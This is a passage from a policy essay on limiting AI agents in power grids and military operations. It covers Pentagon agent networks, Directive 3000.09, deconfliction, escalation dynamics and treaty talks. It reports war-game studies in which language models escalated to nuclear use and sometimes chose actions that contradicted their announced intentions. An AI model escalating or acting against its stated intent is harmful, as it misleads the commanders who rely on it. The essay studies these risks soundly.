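On average, about 86,000 chargers would then start. If they choose independently, their total demand would almost always be within about 5 MW of the 600 MW available. The random delay would still spread out their starts. This works only if somebody knows how many chargers are ready and publishes the probability, and if each company follows it even though cheating would save its customers money.

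The body that runs the grid is best placed to do this because it can see the total. NESO's standard requires its frequency assessments to consider small generators that switch off because of a larger fault. But the standard measures the supply lost when a fault disconnects generators or cables, and a price signal can change how much power thousands of devices draw or supply without any fault. The grid body could require each company to declare the largest change in power its agents could cause in one second and in ten minutes, then add up the declarations for companies that follow the same price or forecast. If the total exceeds the reserve, it could give each company a share of a common cap.

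## Limits in military operations

Armed forces have to plan for an enemy's agents as well as their own, whereas utilities that share a grid all want it to keep running. Most military agents that governments have described publicly give advice, so limits have to cover the advice commanders receive as well as the weapons they use.

### Agents that advise commanders

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), announced Agent Network. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds", according to a press release titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Under the Pentagon's description, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Perez of MeriTalk reports that it will start with decision-making and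 predictive targeting, and that units will share a network of agents instead of building separate tools.

CDAO, the Pentagon office that runs the project, describes the project's scope on its website as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Both descriptions can be true if people choose every target, but an agent that then assigned drones or timed the attack would do more than offer options. The release promises rigorous testing but gives no error rates.

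GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, brings agents into routine staff work. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce* reports that Google supplied eight ready-made agents for tasks such as summarising meetings, and that staff can create others by describing a task in plain language. The service then had about 1.2 million users, and about 26,000 Pentagon employees had completed AI training. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that governing all the agents will be nearly impossible, and that a defence official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. This is a serious problem because staff cannot restrict or stop agents they do not know about.

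Similar tools already influence operations. During the war in Iran, the US military combined Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Together they suggested hundreds of targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, which cites the Washington Post. GIPI's *Pentagon to let AI help direct military ops and planning* describes another US project, Thunderforge, which uses agents to run war games and refine plans.

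Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. It now also identifies friendly forces and keeps drones out of one another's way, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. A mistake in a shared map can mislead every person and machine that uses it, so these systems are relevant here even if they contain no AI agents.

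### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of one model.

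US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may act. Annett and Giordano (2026) therefore overstate the requirement when they write in *Losing the Loop* that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as an official explained to Breaking Defense (2023).

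The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask a human operator for further input. There are no standard figures, so one commander might allow two hours and 5 kilometres, while another allows two days and 50 kilometres.

The directive requires testing in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". This analysis is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test for interacting agents. The directive does not explicitly require two approved weapons that will share an area to be tested together, though a realistic test could reasonably include both. After a weapon is fielded, staff must monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the way people use the weapon.

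Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review if a human operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The testing rules still apply to them.

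#### The overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The September 3 deadline has passed and no replacement appears to be public, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 version.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate committee has tried to define "appropriate levels" more specifically. Its draft defence bill would require ways for people to supervise, interrupt and manually control the systems, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*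 (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near-misses. The draft would give the Pentagon's operational test office more to check, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Whether the directive covers advice

Agents that only advise fall largely outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and other systems that are not weapon systems. The directive could still cover an agent built into a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues and prioritises targets for a human operator. It probably does not cover a separate planning service such as Agent Network, even if most of the reasoning behind an attack happens there.

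CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other machines to attack them. This would cover an agent that assigned drones to targets by itself, but not one that produced a list of targets for a commander to approve. CSIS also proposes applying the directive to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the agent that produced the list, but perhaps also one that schedules fuel deliveries. A more workable rule would apply the testing requirements to every agent whose output can change which target a commander attacks, or when.

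The military cannot rely on its suppliers to fill this gap. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 also restricts suppliers' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify AI systems. This reduces the risk of an unnoticed update during an operation, but it means commanders need a way to stop the agents without the supplier's help.

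### How a chain of advisers narrows a choice

Suppose a headquarters uses four agents in sequence. One picks unusual activity out of sensor reports, another identifies possible targets, a third ranks them and a fourth writes three options for the commander. The best decision is to wait an hour for another surveillance flight. If each agent keeps that possibility in its output 90% of the time, the commander sees it only 66% of the time:

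0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

Annett and Giordano argue that people can keep formal authority while AI systems determine much of the decision by filtering and ranking information beforehand. A commander can reject a bad option but may never notice one that the system left out. Their essay reports no experiment, but its argument is consistent with evidence that people become less attentive when they review long series of AI requests.

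The agents can also make weak evidence look strong. If three of them repeat one mistaken report of a missile launcher, the commander may think three separate sources agree. The error may remain undetected after an attack. Annett and Giordano warn that staff may assess an attack using the same data systems that informed it, and so infer its results instead of observing them.

Several measures would make the narrowing easier to see:

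- Ordinary software adds "wait" and "seek more information" to every set of options.
- Each option shows its original evidence, and one sensor counts as one source however many agents cite it.
- Staff regularly examine a random sample of the possibilities that agents discarded.
- People who did not see the recommendation assess the result from separate evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

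Friendly systems can misidentify one another even when people supervise them. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

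Britain's Ministry of Defence found several contributing causes. The criteria for identifying that type of missile were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its contact with headquarters was indirect.

Within days, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy's and fired at it. On April 2, after a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

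The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If software mistook one allied flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would create about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms could therefore be false, even with an error rate that sounds excellent in a test.

### Limits for friendly forces

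Take an invented base that uses eight interceptor drones to stop hostile drones. Software outside the agents enforces these limits:

| Limit | Rule at the base | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Intercept only within 5 km, and never in the corridor for friendly aircraft | A friendly drone may stray out of the corridor |
| Time | Permission expires after two hours | It may expire during an attack |
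| Target type | Attack only uncrewed aircraft | Software can misclassify an aircraft |
| Deconfliction | Assign each target to one interceptor, and check it against a list of friendly flights | The list may be out of date |
| Lost contact | Select no new target, and return by a planned route | An enemy can jam the signal to remove the defence |
| Escalation | No agent may widen the area, add target types or choose a stronger weapon | A person may respond too slowly to a new threat |

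#### Deconfliction

Deconfliction means assigning routes, areas, times or targets so that friendly systems do not collide, attack one another or duplicate work. If eight interceptors each independently pick one of eight hostile drones at random, an average of 8 × (7/8)⁸ ≈ 2.7 drones will be left without an interceptor. A shared list of assignments would send one interceptor to each drone. Every assignment also needs an expiry time, or an interceptor that crashes will leave its target permanently reserved.

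The list only works if all the systems use it. CSIS notes that US drone manufacturers each supply their own coordination software, and that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, not for deconflicting airspace. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target date for initial capability is October 1, 2027. The command could require one deconfliction standard across the services, but the services already share airspace and need an interim standard before then.

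#### Lost contact

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, although it still requires weapons to stop or request input if they cannot stay within their limits. A commander can restore the rule by making it a condition of each mission.

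Returning to base is not always a safe fallback for drones that lose contact. If jamming cuts off 60 surveillance drones and they all fly back at once, the base's air defences may mistake them for an attack. Germany's solar inverters posed the same kind of danger because many were set to switch off at the same grid frequency. The drones need staggered return times and routes that the air defences have been given in advance.

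#### No automatic escalation

The limit on escalation has to apply to the whole group of agents, because together they can escalate a confrontation without any one of them deciding to start a fight. A surveillance agent might label a boat "hostile", a planning agent might respond by moving armed drones closer, and a third agent might treat the boat's evasive turn as proof of hostility. The headquarters can prevent this by letting agents move forces only within a posture that a commander has set, and by requiring evidence from outside this chain of agents before anyone raises the posture.

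### Agents on the other side

A military shares no rules or registry with an opponent's agents and cannot switch them off. These agents resemble the unknown agents in an open environment, except that their owners may want the military's own agents to fail. An enemy can plant false signals or provoke an accident for political gain. Senator Gallego's office published a question asking the Pentagon whether it had assessed efforts to cause incidents that would make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights abroad.

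Two agents that react to each other can escalate quickly even if each response is only modestly stronger than the move before it. Suppose one agent responds to every move with *a* times that move's strength and the other responds with *b* times. Each full exchange then multiplies the strength by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.2, the multiplier is 1.44. If each response takes two seconds, the strength grows nearly thirteenfold in 28 seconds.

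A harmless example of escalation between automated systems occurred on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's software set its price for a biology textbook at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Although the first program always undercut the second, the price rose by about 27% with each cycle and passed $23 million.

One side can stop the escalation alone. If its opponent responds to each action with 1.2 times the intensity, and it responds with 0.8 times, each round is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as intense as the last, and the exchange fades. But an opponent who notices may keep pushing. A fixed ceiling is harder to exploit, because agents can match a provocation up to a set level and must then ask a commander. Military actions do not fit on one numerical scale, so staff would have to write the ceiling as a list of permitted actions.

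### Simulated crises between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave when they lead opposing countries. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries. Over 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

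In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could contradict the announcement.

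At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. Models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them, but it won three-quarters of the games with a deadline. An evaluation without time pressure could therefore be a poor predictor of a model's advice in a real crisis.

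These results are weak evidence about how often a real crisis would escalate. There were only 21 games, and the models had nothing at stake. The models also chose from a ladder of actions that included many nuclear steps, and they had no ministers, officers or allies to restrain them, as a real leader would.

The set-up of a war game also affects how much the models escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' war game with two simple, non-technical changes and found substantially less escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result counts against the view that escalation is built into the models, but a headquarters can adjust only its own agents.

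Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and compared their decisions with those of teams simulated by language models. The models' decisions matched much of the experts' general approach, but could be more aggressive and differed on individual actions. A military staff should run its own agents through its own exercises many times, varying the deadline and the opponent, and compare their advice with that of officers who have not seen it.

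### Does speed require delegation?

Supporters of delegating to AI agents argue that people are too slow and too few. CSIS reports that one small attack drone can need three to six people, and that most uncrewed systems depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. It adds that the United States cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating. Hegseth made the general argument that "Speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

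The argument is strongest for defence against missiles and massed drones, where waiting for approval can mean being hit. It is weaker on how far behind the United States is, because CSIS writes both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in individual drones and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Critics reply that acting at such speed leaves no chance to notice an error, and that two sides doing so can start a fight neither wanted. Annett and Giordano add that organisations under pressure to adopt a tool quickly are tempted to skip the continuous checks that would reveal its mistakes. However, slower decisions are not necessarily better, and having a person in charge does not always prevent mistakes, as when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado.

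For planned attacks, a headquarters can keep most of the time agents save without rushing the commander's decision, provided that it also caps the number of options. Suppose analysis takes five hours and the commander's review takes one. Agents that finish the analysis in a minute cut the total from six hours to 61 minutes. Shortening the review to ten minutes would save only another 50 minutes. The cap is needed because a commander can't spend an hour reviewing each proposal if agents produce 60 an hour.

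There is a reasonable case for letting machines engage incoming weapons within tight bounds, but little case for hurrying a strike on a target that will still be there in an hour. The hardest cases involve moving targets that may disappear within minutes. Supporters of delegation in these cases would need to show that agents misidentify targets less often than trained crews do under jamming and deception, while critics would need to show that a few minutes of review catch enough errors to justify the missed opportunities.

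### International talks after November 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate one. They instead assigned an expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide afterwards whether the instrument is binding.

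The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty position, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

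The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Supporters of a treaty could move to a forum without a veto, but the main military powers might then refuse to accept the resulting rules.

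Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover agents that only advise commanders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same disagreement in the United States. The UN's working description covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a chain of agents that leaves a commander with one realistic option.

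#### Narrower agreements between rivals

Rivals have agreed on narrower rules before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks between their ships and aircraft. It limited no weapons, and each side could see whether the other was complying. Similar rules could cover encounters between uncrewed forces:

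| Possible rule | How the other side could check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep uncrewed craft a minimum distance from the other side's ships | Radar and cameras | Jamming can push a craft off course |
| Report a malfunction at once on a staffed hotline | The call arrives or it does not | A state could disguise an attack as a malfunction |
| Notify the other side before large drone exercises | Satellites and radar | Notice reveals military plans |
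| Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Almost impossible from outside | A state could break the promise secretly |

The last rule already has some political support. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Senate committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the committee's draft, a president could make the final decision while relying on agents to interpret the warning, choose the targets and write the options.
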